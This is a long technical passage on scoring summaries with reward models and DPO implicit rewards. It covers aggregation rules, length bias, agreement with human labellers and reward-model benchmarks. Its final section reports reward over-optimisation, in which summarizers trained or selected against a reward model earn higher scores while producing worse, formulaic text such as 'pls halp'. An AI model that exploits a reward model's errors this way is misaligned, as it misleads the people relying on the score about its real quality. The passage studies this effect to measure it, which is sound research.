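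In that problem, a summarizer π should maximize its average reward after the KL penalty,

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π₀ and β are the starting model and the penalty strength, as before. For any document x, the best possible summarizer is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

It takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the total of these products over all possible summaries, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

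r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the original objective gives β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is at its maximum when the divergence is zero and π equals π*.

DPO substitutes the rearranged formula into the pairwise loss. The term β log Z(x) cancels because it is the same for both summaries of a document, so the loss depends only on the two log-ratios. After training, β times the log-ratio is the model's implicit reward. Apart from the missing β log Z(x), it equals the reward for which the trained model would be the best possible summarizer.

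For example, suppose there are only two possible summaries, A and B. The starting model gives each a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. Multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) gives 0.5 × e = 1.36 for A and 0.5 for B, so Z is 1.86 and the new probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. The log-ratios are log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62. Neither equals the summary's reward, but they differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do, and adding log Z = 0.62 to each gives back 1 and 0.

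The probability of a summary is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the end marker. Its log-ratio is therefore a sum with one term per token:

r_t = β log π(token t | x, earlier tokens) − β log π₀(token t | x, earlier tokens)

A token has a positive reward if DPO training made it more likely at that point in the text and a negative one if training made it less likely. Anyone who has both the trained model and its starting model can calculate these rewards for any summary, including one written by another system or a person. The derivation requires adding up the token rewards to get the summary's score.

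Huang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models and DPO models on the same TL;DR comparisons in the same order, and found that the DPO models' implicit rewards predicted labellers' choices less accurately. This held for all three model sizes and four random seeds. One of several possible causes they suggest is that an ordinary reward model can change a score a lot by adjusting its linear head, whereas DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to achieve the same change. An ordinary reward model therefore looks like the better choice for a team that already has labelled comparisons and only wants a metric.

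### Why token rewards are not unique

Judgements of whole summaries say little about how a model should divide the credit among tokens. Let Φ, called a potential, be any function that assigns a number to a document together with the part of a summary written so far. Potential-based shaping changes each token reward by the step in Φ at that token:

r′_t = r_t + Φ(text after token t) − Φ(text before token t)

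In the sum, each intermediate value of Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. Only the end points remain:

sum of r′_t = sum of r_t + Φ(finished summary) − Φ(document alone)

If Φ is 0 for every finished summary, the total changes by −Φ(document alone). This is another per-document constant, so it doesn't change how a document's summaries rank by total or the pairwise loss of a model trained on totals. One therefore cannot tell from comparisons which version of the token rewards is right.

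The other rules lack this protection. For P and Q, suppose Φ is 2 for the document alone and 0 once the summary has begun. The first token of each summary then loses 2 points, which reduces the totals from 2.0 and 3.0 to 0 and 1.0. Q still leads by one point. But the averages fall from 0.40 to 0 for P and from 0.25 to 0.083 for Q, so the ranking by average reverses. Both summaries lose the same 2 points, but dividing by different lengths lowers their averages by different amounts. The unknown β log Z(x) in DPO causes the same problem. The average log-ratio is the reward minus β log Z(x), all divided by the length, so the constant doesn't cancel between summaries of different lengths.

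The minimum can change even if the totals do not. Another potential could spread Q's total of 3.0 evenly over its twelve tokens, so that each has a reward of 0.25 and none shows the penalty for the wrong name. Q would then have a minimum of 0.25 and beat P, whose minimum is 0.

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) deliberately uses shaping to give a model in training more detailed feedback than a single score at the end. It takes an ordinary reward model, with no extra training to give token rewards, and defines each token's reward as the change in the model's output after that token is added. These changes add up to the final score minus the output for the prompt alone. Two summaries of one document therefore rank exactly as they would under the original reward model, so the sum gives an evaluator no new information.

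The individual token rewards in RED are less trustworthy than their total because they come from the model's untrained outputs before the end marker. In the summary that Huang and colleagues printed, the output rises from −3.93 to −1.83 at "alone" and to 0.24 at the question mark. RED would give these two tokens rewards of 2.10 and 2.07, probably more because the sentence is ending than because of the quality of either token. An average of these rewards would also depend on the model's output for the prompt alone, which is also untrained.

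Using the minimum token reward is risky with DPO because some tokens have extreme values. Im and colleagues examined the log-ratios of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after DPO training. Most tokens were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest token in a response was typically around −10, which means that training had made it about 22,000 times less likely. A metric based on the minimum would rank responses by these outliers alone. The outliers also have a large effect on a sum, since one token at −10 cancels four at 2.5.

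Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, acknowledge that token rewards are not unique and adopt the DPO log-ratio as a convention. They then replace the plain sum with a weighted one, in which a small network sets each token's weight based on the size of its reward and how uncertain the starting model was at that point. The weights in each response average 1. They shifted during training, and only about a third of the tokens in the top fifth early on were still there at the end. A list of a summary's "most important" tokens can therefore depend on when training stopped.

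### Should implicit rewards be summed or averaged?

The derivation of DPO supports summing the token rewards, but several newer methods average them, mainly because length affects the sum. This effect is easiest to see in a scorer that uses only the summary's log-probability, without a starting model. Every token has a probability below 1, so its logarithm is negative and each extra token lowers the total. If the log-probabilities average −2 per token, a 30-token summary scores −60 and a 40-token summary scores −80, however good the additional content is.

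Stiennon and colleagues' comparison of metrics includes such a scorer, the log-probability of a summary under a supervised model. It agreed with the rule "the longer summary is better" on only 28.9% of pairs, so, leaving ties aside, it scored the shorter summary higher about 71% of the time. This happens because each extra token adds a negative number to the total, not because of labellers or reward models' own bias towards longer summaries.

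Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, train on preferences using the average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant, as the reward, with no starting model for comparison. They argue that using the summed log-probability would force training to inflate the probabilities of long texts whenever the preferred text is longer. People also often use the average to rank candidate texts from a language model. After DPO training, by contrast, ranking by average log-probability reversed the order of about half the pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly.

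In Meng and colleagues' experiments, SimPO performed much worse without averaging. They used AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares a model's answers to 805 chat questions with a rival's, with an adjustment for length. A Mistral model with only basic instruction training won 21.5% of comparisons after SimPO, but 11.9% when trained with the sum instead of the average. For a more thoroughly trained Mistral model, the figures were 32.1% and 19.1%. Without averaging, the models tended to produce long, repetitive text.

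These results do not apply directly to DPO, because DPO subtracts the starting model's log-probability from each term. A long summary has a low probability under both models, so the subtraction cancels much of the length effect. It also means that a token reward can be positive or negative. Meng and colleagues see this cancellation as a partial substitute for averaging. On new texts, the correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 for a model trained with summed log-probabilities, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO.

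When they also averaged the log-ratios in DPO, the results were mixed. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 15.1% to 21.0% for the first Mistral model, almost as high as with SimPO, but fell from 26.8% to 21.7% for the second. They attribute this to the training data. In the first model's data, the preferred answers tended to be longer than the rejected ones, while in the second's the lengths were similar, so there was little bias to correct. If they are right, averaging helps correct a length bias in the data but can make results worse when that bias is absent.

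Work from 2026 has not settled whether to sum or average token rewards. Im and colleagues average over tokens in their modified version of DPO, partly because the probability of a whole response shrinks so quickly with length that small changes per token add up to large ones. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, average the log-ratios when training a small mathematics model, so that the preference signal favours neither short nor long solutions. But Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary DPO, which uses the sum, beat SimPO, which uses the average, in all four of their set-ups. DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 41.7% against SimPO's 39.8% in one set-up, and 40.8% against 34.8% in another. These win rates are not adjusted for length, so they could favour a method that produces longer answers, and SimPO also differs from DPO in ways other than averaging.

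All of this evidence is indirect for someone who wants to score summaries. It comes from chat and mathematics, and it mostly concerns the quality of the text a model writes after training, rather than how well it scores other people's text. The closest result is Meng and colleagues' finding that SimPO's rewards matched preference labels on new pairs more often than DPO's did. But SimPO both averages and drops the starting model, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. The pairs were also answers to general prompts, labeled by automatic judges.

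Part of the disagreement disappears when training and scoring are considered separately. The argument for the sum applies to a model trained with sums in its loss. If the loss used averages, training fitted those averages to the labels, so they are that model's reward scores whether or not they correspond to the reward in the reinforcement-learning problem. Nothing in the derivation of DPO implies that the sum would be a better score for such a model.

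### Matching the rule to the training

A reward score should use the same aggregation rule that the model was trained with. For an ordinary reward model, that is the value at the end marker. Standard DPO sums the log-ratios, while SimPO and length-normalized DPO use an average. A model like Yang and colleagues' should use the rule in its training loss. Scoring should also match training in the value of β, any scaling by length, and whether the end marker counts as a token.

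Any other choice creates a new metric, which could be better. The average log-ratio of a standard DPO model might agree with readers more often than the sum does if the training data had taught the model to favour long summaries. But the loss gives no reason to expect this, and the training results apply only to the original rule, so finding out requires a new comparison with human judgements. A score gap under the new metric also can't be interpreted as log-odds until someone has checked that this holds.

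SimPO needs that check even with its own rule, because its loss includes a margin by which the preferred text should outscore the other. The chance that labellers prefer y₁ becomes σ(gap − margin). With the margin of 1.6 that Meng and colleagues used for one Mistral model, two summaries with equal scores would each have a 17% chance of being preferred to the other. The two chances should add up to 100%, so these figures can't be real preference rates. A team would have to fit the conversion from gaps to percentages on labelled pairs.

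A test of the two aggregation rules also needs pairs like P and Q, where the lengths differ and the sum and the average give different rankings. The two rules always agree when both summaries have the same number of tokens, so a test set in which all summaries are about equally long can't show which rule is better.

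## How well reward scores match human preferences, and their known errors

A reward model's score may not match readers' judgements, even when it is computed exactly as it was in training. The fairest test uses summaries from ordinary summarizers, where the score was not used to train the summarizer or filter its output. On such summaries, reward models predict human judgements much better than ROUGE does, and the larger ones do about as well as a second human labeller. Reward models also make systematic errors, especially about length.

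### Ratings of news summaries

Böhm and colleagues compared their reward model with ROUGE on ratings that Chaganty and colleagues published in 2018. The ratings covered 500 CNN/DM articles with five summaries each, four from different summarizers and one human-written reference. The rank correlation between ROUGE-1 and the ratings was 0.290. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L did slightly worse, and the best of twelve metrics that use the reference reached 0.329. The reward model reached 0.505 without using the reference.

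The team also tested how well each metric picks out good summaries. They called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and it ranked in the top two of the five for its article. Only 39% of the summaries ROUGE-1 picked were good, and it found 43% of all the good ones. The reward model did much better, at 56% and 61%, but 44% of the summaries it picked were still not good.

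The result depended heavily on the model's text encoder. The best version put a small trained network on top of BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. Replacing BERT with an encoder that started with only the meanings of individual words lowered the correlation to 0.318, about the same as for the reference-based metrics. The reward model also had an advantage in this test because its training summaries came from the same summarizers as the test summaries.

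### Choosing between two summaries

Stiennon and colleagues ran a test that is harder in one respect, because both summaries in each pair came from the same summarizer with the same settings. A metric therefore couldn't do well just by scoring the better summarizer higher. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method picked the same summary as a labeller. Guessing would give 50%. The TL;DR summaries came from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised summarizer, and the CNN/DM summaries came from a 6.7-billion-parameter one that the team had fine-tuned on that dataset. The reward models were trained only on Reddit posts.

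| Method | TL;DR | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 70.8% | 66.5% |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | 65.8% | 64.8% |
| Another labeller | 68.6% | 66.9% |
| Panel of several labellers | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| Log-probability under the 6.7-billion supervised model | 61.9% | 47.6% |
| More copying from the document | 58.0% | 49.6% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 55.2% |
| Longer summary | 54.4% | 62.4% |

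On TL;DR, the larger reward model agreed with labellers slightly more often than they agreed with each other. On CNN/DM the two rates were almost equal, but the rate of agreement between labellers has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, so the true gap could easily be larger. In a repeat of the TL;DR test with summaries from the larger supervised summarizer, the reward model agreed with labellers 69.7% of the time, and labellers agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

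A reward model can predict a labeller's choice better than another labeller can. Suppose that 80% of labellers would choose the first of two summaries. Two labellers picked at random would both choose the first 64% of the time and both choose the second 4% of the time, so they would agree 68% of the time. A model that always picks the more popular summary would agree with a random labeller 80% of the time, because only the labeller's choice varies.

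A reward model's accuracy can therefore exceed the rate at which labellers agree with each other, which is 68.6% for TL;DR. If every pair were about equally difficult, a perfect model could reach about 80%. If labellers were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it could reach only 68.6%. The panel's 74.4% suggests that the real ceiling is between these figures and that the larger reward model could still have improved by a few points. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the first public benchmark for reward models, puts the ceiling for datasets like this one at 60% to 70% because annotators disagree, but that looks too low for TL;DR.

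Reward models become more accurate with more training data and more parameters, but slowly. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

The last row of the table is the most worrying. Always choosing the longer summary is little better than guessing on TL;DR, but on CNN/DM it is right 62.4% of the time, only 4.1 points behind the larger reward model. That model scored the longer news summary higher in 64.7% of pairs and the shorter one higher in the other 35.3%. The two methods make the same choice whenever the model scores the longer summary higher, so the model's whole lead comes from the pairs where it chose the shorter one. It must therefore have chosen the shorter summary correctly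 in 19.7% of all pairs and incorrectly in 15.6%.

For news, labellers agreed with the reward model about 72% of the time when it scored the longer summary higher, but only about 56% of the time when it scored the shorter one higher. The same calculation for TL;DR gives 73% and 68%. These are estimates, because the published rates may not all cover exactly the same pairs. They suggest that, for news, a reward score is much weaker evidence when it favours the shorter summary. One likely reason TL;DR differs is that its summaries were all written to fit a narrow range of lengths, so length could matter less.

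### Clear-cut and disputed training pairs

The choice of training comparisons also affects what a reward model learns. Some pairs in the TL;DR data have votes from many labellers, who don't always agree. Twenty-two labellers split evenly between two summaries of a post about a road trip, while all 22 chose the same summary of a post about dating a married man. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained four reward models on 2,000 pairs each: those with the most agreement, those with the least, a representative range, and a random sample.

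They then compared the models' scores with SummEval, a set of expert ratings of machine-written CNN/DM summaries. The table shows Kendall correlations, which measure how often two rankings put pairs of items in the same order.

| Metric | Factual consistency | Relevance | Coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, most agreement | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Reward model, least agreement | 0.29 | 0.09 | −0.13 | 0.27 |
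| Reward model, range of agreement | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Reward model, random sample | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Three of the four reward models beat ROUGE on most qualities, even though they were trained on Reddit posts. The fourth, trained on pairs of summaries with close votes, did worse than ROUGE-1 on all four qualities, which is unsurprising because a close vote is weak evidence of which summary is better.

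The model trained on a range of agreement was the most accurate of the four at predicting labellers' choices on 1,267 new comparisons, and the best at ranking by coherence and relevance. But it did worse than both versions of ROUGE on factual consistency. A team that chose its reward model by accuracy on preference pairs would have picked this one without noticing this weakness.

The exact figures deserve some caution. Gooding and Mansoor don't state whether they correlated scores for individual summaries or averages for whole summarizers. Correlations this high suggest they used averages, in which case chance could change the results a lot because there were only a handful of summarizers to rank. They also note that the random sample had a similar mix of agreement levels to the representative one. Yet the two models' correlations with factual consistency were 0.69 and 0.35, a difference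 that is hard to explain by the level of agreement alone.

### Improved and damaged summaries

Correlations show how often a reward model is wrong but not which errors it makes, so Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve existing summaries with small edits. Other labellers, who didn't know which version was edited, then chose between the two. They preferred the edited summary 85.6% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 83.7% of the time.

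The reward model favoured the improved version about as often as people did when the edit lengthened the summary (89.2% against 88.6%), but less often when the edit shortened it (66.0% against 76.2%). These figures come from the full results in the paper's appendix. The main text gives 62.6% and 76.4% for edits that shortened the summary. Only about a quarter of the edits did so, so this gap hardly affects the overall average.

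People also chose the shorter edits less often than the longer ones, by about 12 percentage points. The shorter edits may have improved the summaries less, or labellers may mildly prefer longer summaries. The reward model's difference was about 23 points, so it seems to have learned that preference and exaggerated it.

Many of the edits changed only a word or two, and the scores often moved in the right direction. The paper lists seven random examples of very small edits that changed the score by more than half a point. The score correctly rose in six of them. In the seventh, the edit concerned whether the writer had lost a good friend or a good phone, and the improved version scored 0.64 points lower. That difference corresponds to a prediction that only 35% of labellers would prefer the correction.

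The researchers also built pairs in which one version was meant to be clearly worse. The last two columns show how often each reward model scored the better version higher.

| Better version | Worse version | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | The same with people's roles swapped | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| First three sentences of the post | The same sentences shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
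| Title of the post | Title of another post in the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| Title of the post | The title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference summary | The same with "What should I do?" added | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| Reference summary | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5% | 59.5% |

Both models reliably gave lower scores to summaries that mixed up who did what or belonged to a different post. The larger model did far worse than the smaller one on the repeated title, which is clearly a flaw because the second copy adds nothing. It also did worse on the three random sentences, but how often a model should favor the reference there is less certain, because the team didn't report how often people would choose it over those sentences.

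On posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't usually ask for advice, the smaller model still scored the summary with "What should I do?" added higher about two thirds of the time. A likely cause is that most training posts came from relationship forums, where people often do want advice. Labellers were also instructed to look for summaries that serve the same purpose as the post, so they would usually have favoured a closing question. The smaller model apparently learned to reward the question itself, whether or not the post had asked one.

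How much these errors affect an evaluation depends on how often real summarizers make the same mistakes. Repetition is common enough to matter. Böhm and colleagues found repeated sentences in four of 30 summaries from one news summarizer, and readers gave those four an average of 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 3. A reward model that fails to penalize repetition could overrate a summarizer like that one.

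### Controlling for length

Removing every effect of length from a score would be a mistake, because a longer summary can include more of what matters. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers' overall ratings tracked coverage closely. Whether the extra coverage is worth the extra reading depends on what the summary is for. But a summarizer can also raise its score by writing slightly longer summaries that are no better, and readers of a comparison need to know if that has happened.

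The team estimated this for human preferences with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options. They gave it the identity of the two summarizers and the ratio of the summaries' lengths:

P(labeller prefers A's summary) = σ( s_A − s_B + c × log(length of A's summary / length of B's summary) )

Fitting this model to the comparisons gives a strength s for each summarizer and a number c for the effect of length. Setting the length ratio to 1 gives the predicted result at equal length, because the logarithm of 1 is zero and so the last term becomes zero.

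Suppose summarizer A wins 70% of its comparisons with B, its summaries are always 20% longer, and the length coefficient c is 1.25. A 70% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.85, and length contributes 1.25 × log 1.2 = 0.23 of that. The remaining 0.62 corresponds to a length-adjusted win rate of 65%.

Controlling for length lowered labellers' preference for the summarizers trained on human feedback over the reference summaries by about 5 percentage points. Labellers would still have preferred the larger summarizer's summaries to the references about 65% of the time. Length also explained about a third of the larger summarizer's lead over the supervised summarizer of the same size.

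A team can check whether a reward model overvalues length by fitting the same equation twice, once to labellers' choices and once to the choices implied by the reward scores for the same pairs. If c is larger for the reward scores, the reward model gives length more weight than people do. If the two values are similar, the labellers share the model's preference for longer summaries, and removing it would make the metric match their choices less well.

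One weakness of the method is that it uses a single value of c, as if extra length always helped by the same proportion. For CNN/DM, the team estimated the effect separately for each summarizer, using ratings from 1 to 7. An extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.87 points higher for a summarizer whose output averaged 175 characters, but only 0.14 points higher for the references, which averaged 314. A correction estimated on short summaries could therefore be far too large for long ones.

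Comparing only summaries of similar length avoids this assumption. *Blind to the Human Touch*, a 2026 study of language models as judges of summaries, keeps only articles whose human-written summary has 95 to 105 words, and asks the judges to consider summaries written to the same target length. This leaves a much smaller test set, with 286 articles from CNN/DM, and the results apply only to summaries of about 100 words.

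Other automatic metrics have length problems too. In a test by Böhm and colleagues, the summarizer with the longest output, averaging 94.5 tokens, had higher ROUGE scores than two others that averaged about 84 tokens. Readers rated its summaries lower, at 1.66 out of 3, compared with 2.27 and 2.52 for the other two.

Recent work on chat models shows that length bias is hard to remove without causing new errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that Bu and colleagues tried two methods in 2025, one that balanced lengths in the training data and one that separated length from the rest of the score. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

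*One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes that padding should never lift a wrong answer's score above a right one's, which is a more limited goal than making scores independent of length. The study uses mathematics questions because one can shorten or pad an answer without changing whether it is correct. The repeated title is a similar test for summaries. A more realistic version would add empty phrases to a summary and check that its score doesn't rise.

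Length is one of several surface features that can affect a score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also measures the effects of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the prompt. Overlap matters most for summaries, because a reward model that gave higher scores for it would encourage copying. However, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model chose the summary with more copying about as often as their labellers did, in 55.5% of TL;DR pairs (58.0% for labellers) and 51.7% of CNN/DM pairs (49.6% for labellers).

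### Factual accuracy

A reward model trained on overall preferences can favour an inaccurate summary because labellers sometimes do. Stiennon and colleagues chose an example to illustrate this. A woman planning her wedding is afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law while they shop for a dress, and is also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covers both worries but wrongly claims that she has doubts about trying on dresses. The other is accurate but mentions only the crying. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one.

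That may be a reasonable judgement for a general measure of quality, but it means a high reward score doesn't guarantee that a summary is accurate. A team that cares about accuracy should measure it separately.

Gehrmann tested ways of scoring summaries on SEAHORSE, a collection by Clark and colleagues (2023) of more than 100,000 human judgements of summaries in several languages. The task was to judge whether a summary is attributable to its article, meaning that the article supports everything in it. The test used 7,793 of the 18,330 available examples, because some of the source articles were missing. A metric that Clark and colleagues had trained on SEAHORSE judgements had a correlation of 0.59 with the human answers, compared with 0.13 for ROUGE-L.

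Gehrmann also gave six general-purpose language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, the same instructions as the human annotators and asked for a yes-or-no answer. Their correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.50. These models were prompted judges, not reward models trained to predict preferences, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a reward model detects factual errors. It does suggest that training a model on the specific quality being judged helps, since a fairly small dedicated model beat much larger general ones.

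But the gap may overstate the difference in ability. The dedicated metric was trained on the same kind of annotations it was tested on, so it could have learned any habits peculiar to those annotators. The prompted judges agreed with the human annotator 70% to 74% of the time, and two annotators agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so many of the judges' apparent errors could be noise in the labels. Gehrmann acknowledges that other researchers have found prompted judges ahead of dedicated metrics in similar tests. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the comparison would need repeating with those.

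### Reward model benchmarks

Since 2024, most new reward models have come with scores on public benchmarks. These scores make it easy to compare models, but they are weak evidence of how well a model judges summaries. Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench mainly from questions about chat, safety and reasoning. They also included 9,000 of the TL;DR test comparisons in a section called "Prior Sets", which averages accuracy over four older datasets and counts for half as much as each of the other sections.

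The results in that section differ from the rest. Among the 20 best open models, ordinary reward models scored between 71% and 75% on the older datasets, while models trained with DPO scored between 48% and 56%, close to guessing. Success on chat doesn't guarantee success on older human preference data. One DPO model with 70 billion parameters got 97.5% of the easier chat questions right but scored only 52.8% on the older datasets. The section combines four datasets, so it's unclear how much of the failure was on summaries.

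*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. Most of its 1,865 prompts come from real conversations that earlier benchmarks had not used, and guessing is right only 25% of the time in most sections, which offer four responses to choose from. The best reward model in the paper averaged 84.1%. The six sections cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers, but not summarization.

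The section on factual accuracy is the closest to summary evaluation, and the best overall model scored 84.6% on it. But it mostly tests whether an answer to a user's question contains errors, which a model can often judge from general knowledge. A summary has to match its document, even when the document is wrong or describes private events that no model could know about. A reward model could therefore do well on this section and still miss a detail that the summarizer invented.

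Malik and colleagues also checked whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is. They used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on seven tasks, and the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. This is encouraging for ranking texts with a reward model, although the tasks covered areas such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The score was much worse at predicting which reward model would train the best language model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had earlier found a similar problem with the original RewardBench, where the higher-scoring of the top models tended to produce worse results when used for training.

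Benchmarks based on people's actual choices give lower and more variable figures. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on chat responses where a person had picked a clear winner. A public model agreed with the person in 57% of programming cases and 71% of mathematics cases, with other topics in between. A proprietary model did better on every topic, at 72% to 88%. The public model scored 60% on general prompts, while a reward model from 2020 scored 66.5% on news summaries, but the two tests are too different to compare directly.

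Reward models do even worse when users want different things. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 cases in which the prompt conveys a particular preference and the model has to pick the response that fits it. The best model succeeded 49.27% of the time. This suggests that adding "keep it brief" to the input may not make a reward model score summaries as a reader in a hurry would.

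The other current benchmarks have similar gaps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports results on several that test helpfulness, harmlessness, logical correctness and resistance to misleading style. A reward model can therefore score well on many benchmarks without any evidence that it can judge a summary.

Gehrmann shows why a specialized metric is worth testing as well. On a translation benchmark designed for reward models, CometKiwi, a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters, picked the better of two translations into Chinese 86% of the time, compared with 80% and 79% for the two best language models. It did worse than both on translations into English. The benchmark's original comparison included no translation metrics, so it could not have shown either result.

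Some fields now have their own benchmarks for reward models. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tests them on pairs of legal responses. Models that process both responses together can be biased towards whichever comes first, so the benchmark presents each pair to them in both orders. A benchmark for summaries could use the same design, but it would also need documents of different lengths. Stiennon's team trained its reward models using only short Reddit posts, and their success on news articles doesn't show that they could judge summaries of book chapters or long reports.

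Long documents are difficult for conventional metrics too. For *SQuALITY*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022) hired people to summarise short stories of 3,000 to 6,000 words. Common automatic metrics correlated very poorly with human judgements of summary quality, and using several reference summaries instead of one didn't help. Collecting enough judgements to train or test a reward model on such material would be expensive, because just reading one story took 20 to 40 minutes.

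## Scoring a summarizer that was trained on the same reward

Reward models predict labellers' choices fairly well on summaries from ordinary summarizers. But a team that has a reward model has usually already used it to train a new summarizer or to choose among a summarizer's drafts, and now wants to know how much better the summaries are. The reward score will almost certainly have risen, because both methods favour summaries that score higher. Some of the rise reflects better summaries, and the rest comes from summaries that the reward model overrates.

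### How selection inflates a score

Suppose the reward score of a summary is its true quality plus an error:

score = quality + error

Suppose also that, across a summarizer's drafts for one document, quality and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. The highest of 64 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-64 raises the score by about 3.3 points. Because quality and error have equal variance, half of this rise is better quality and half is error, about 1.65 points each.

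The reward model is as accurate as before. Its errors average zero over all the drafts, so it gives a fair average for a summarizer that never used it. But it overrates the drafts it picked, on average, because an overrated draft is more likely to win. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normally distributed errors: the share of the gain that is real equals Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)). With an error variance of 0.25 instead of 1, 80% of the gain would be real.

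This inflation can reverse a comparison. Suppose another team improves the same summarizer using better training examples and not the reward model, and both quality and reward score rise by 2 points. Best-of-64 raises the reward score by 3.3 points, so it ranks higher even though its summaries are worse.

A second reward model helps only as far as its errors differ from the first model's. If its errors have the same variance as the first model's and a correlation of 0.5 with them, it shares on average half of the 1.65 points of error and gives a gain of about 2.5. This is closer to the true gain but still above 2, so the second model would also rank the wrong summarizer higher. A scorer with independent errors would give a gain of 1.65 on average.

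### What labellers thought of over-optimised summaries

In practice, unlike in the example, more selection can make the summaries worse. Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train summarizers against an earlier version of their smaller reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the output with the reference summaries. Light optimisation produced summaries that labellers liked better. With more optimisation, their preference fell behind the reward model's predictions and then dropped. Eventually, higher reward scores went with summaries that labellers liked less.

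One of these summarizers ended up 250 nats from its starting point, compared with 14 and 18 nats for the two in the study's main results. For a post about a broken fridge, it wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with a profane demand for change and the words "pls halp". It used almost the same wording, including the phrase "negatively effecting", for posts about gymnastics, a roommate's rent and unemployment. The researchers note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post. The summarizer probably writes this way because each fragment imitates something labellers value in a summary of a request for advice, such as the conflict, the attempted solution or the plea for help. Anyone who read ten of the summaries would notice this problem, which would not be visible in an average reward score.

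The team also tested selection without further training. They drew up to 2,048 drafts per post from the smaller supervised summarizer and kept the one that scored best on ROUGE or on one of three reward models: the two final ones and an earlier one trained on about three quarters as much data. Labellers' preference for the selected drafts peaked at fewer drafts per post, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. ROUGE was over-optimised even though it, unlike the reward models, compared each draft with a reference summary, so using a reference doesn't protect a metric from over-optimisation.

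Best-of-2,048 corresponds to a KL divergence of only 6.6 nats. The formula behind this figure depends only on how a draft ranks. Let u be the share of the summarizer's drafts that score lower than a given draft. For a random draft, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but for the best of N its density is N u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density over the winning drafts:

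average of [ log N + (N − 1) log u ] = log N − (N − 1)/N

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/N for the winners. The result is exact only if no two drafts tie. A summarizer that often writes the same summary twice has less to choose from, so in general the formula is an upper bound, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?*

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare different methods. Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-N and PPO gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, although PPO had moved further from the supervised summarizer. A low KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward model's score is trustworthy.

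### Does the reward model judge optimised summaries worse?

Stiennon and colleagues also measured agreement on pairs of summaries from their larger summarizer trained on human feedback. The larger reward model picked the same summary as a labeller in 62.3% of pairs, down from about 70% for the supervised summarizer of the same size. ROUGE's agreement with labellers fell from about 57% to 49.9%, no better than guessing. The reward model's lower agreement does not by itself show that optimisation had damaged its judgement.

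But labellers agreed with each other on only 60.4% of these pairs, down from about 71%, so at least part of the reward model's decline probably reflects harder pairs. The standard error of the 60.4% is 5.9 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 72%, and harder pairs could explain all of the decline or very little of it.

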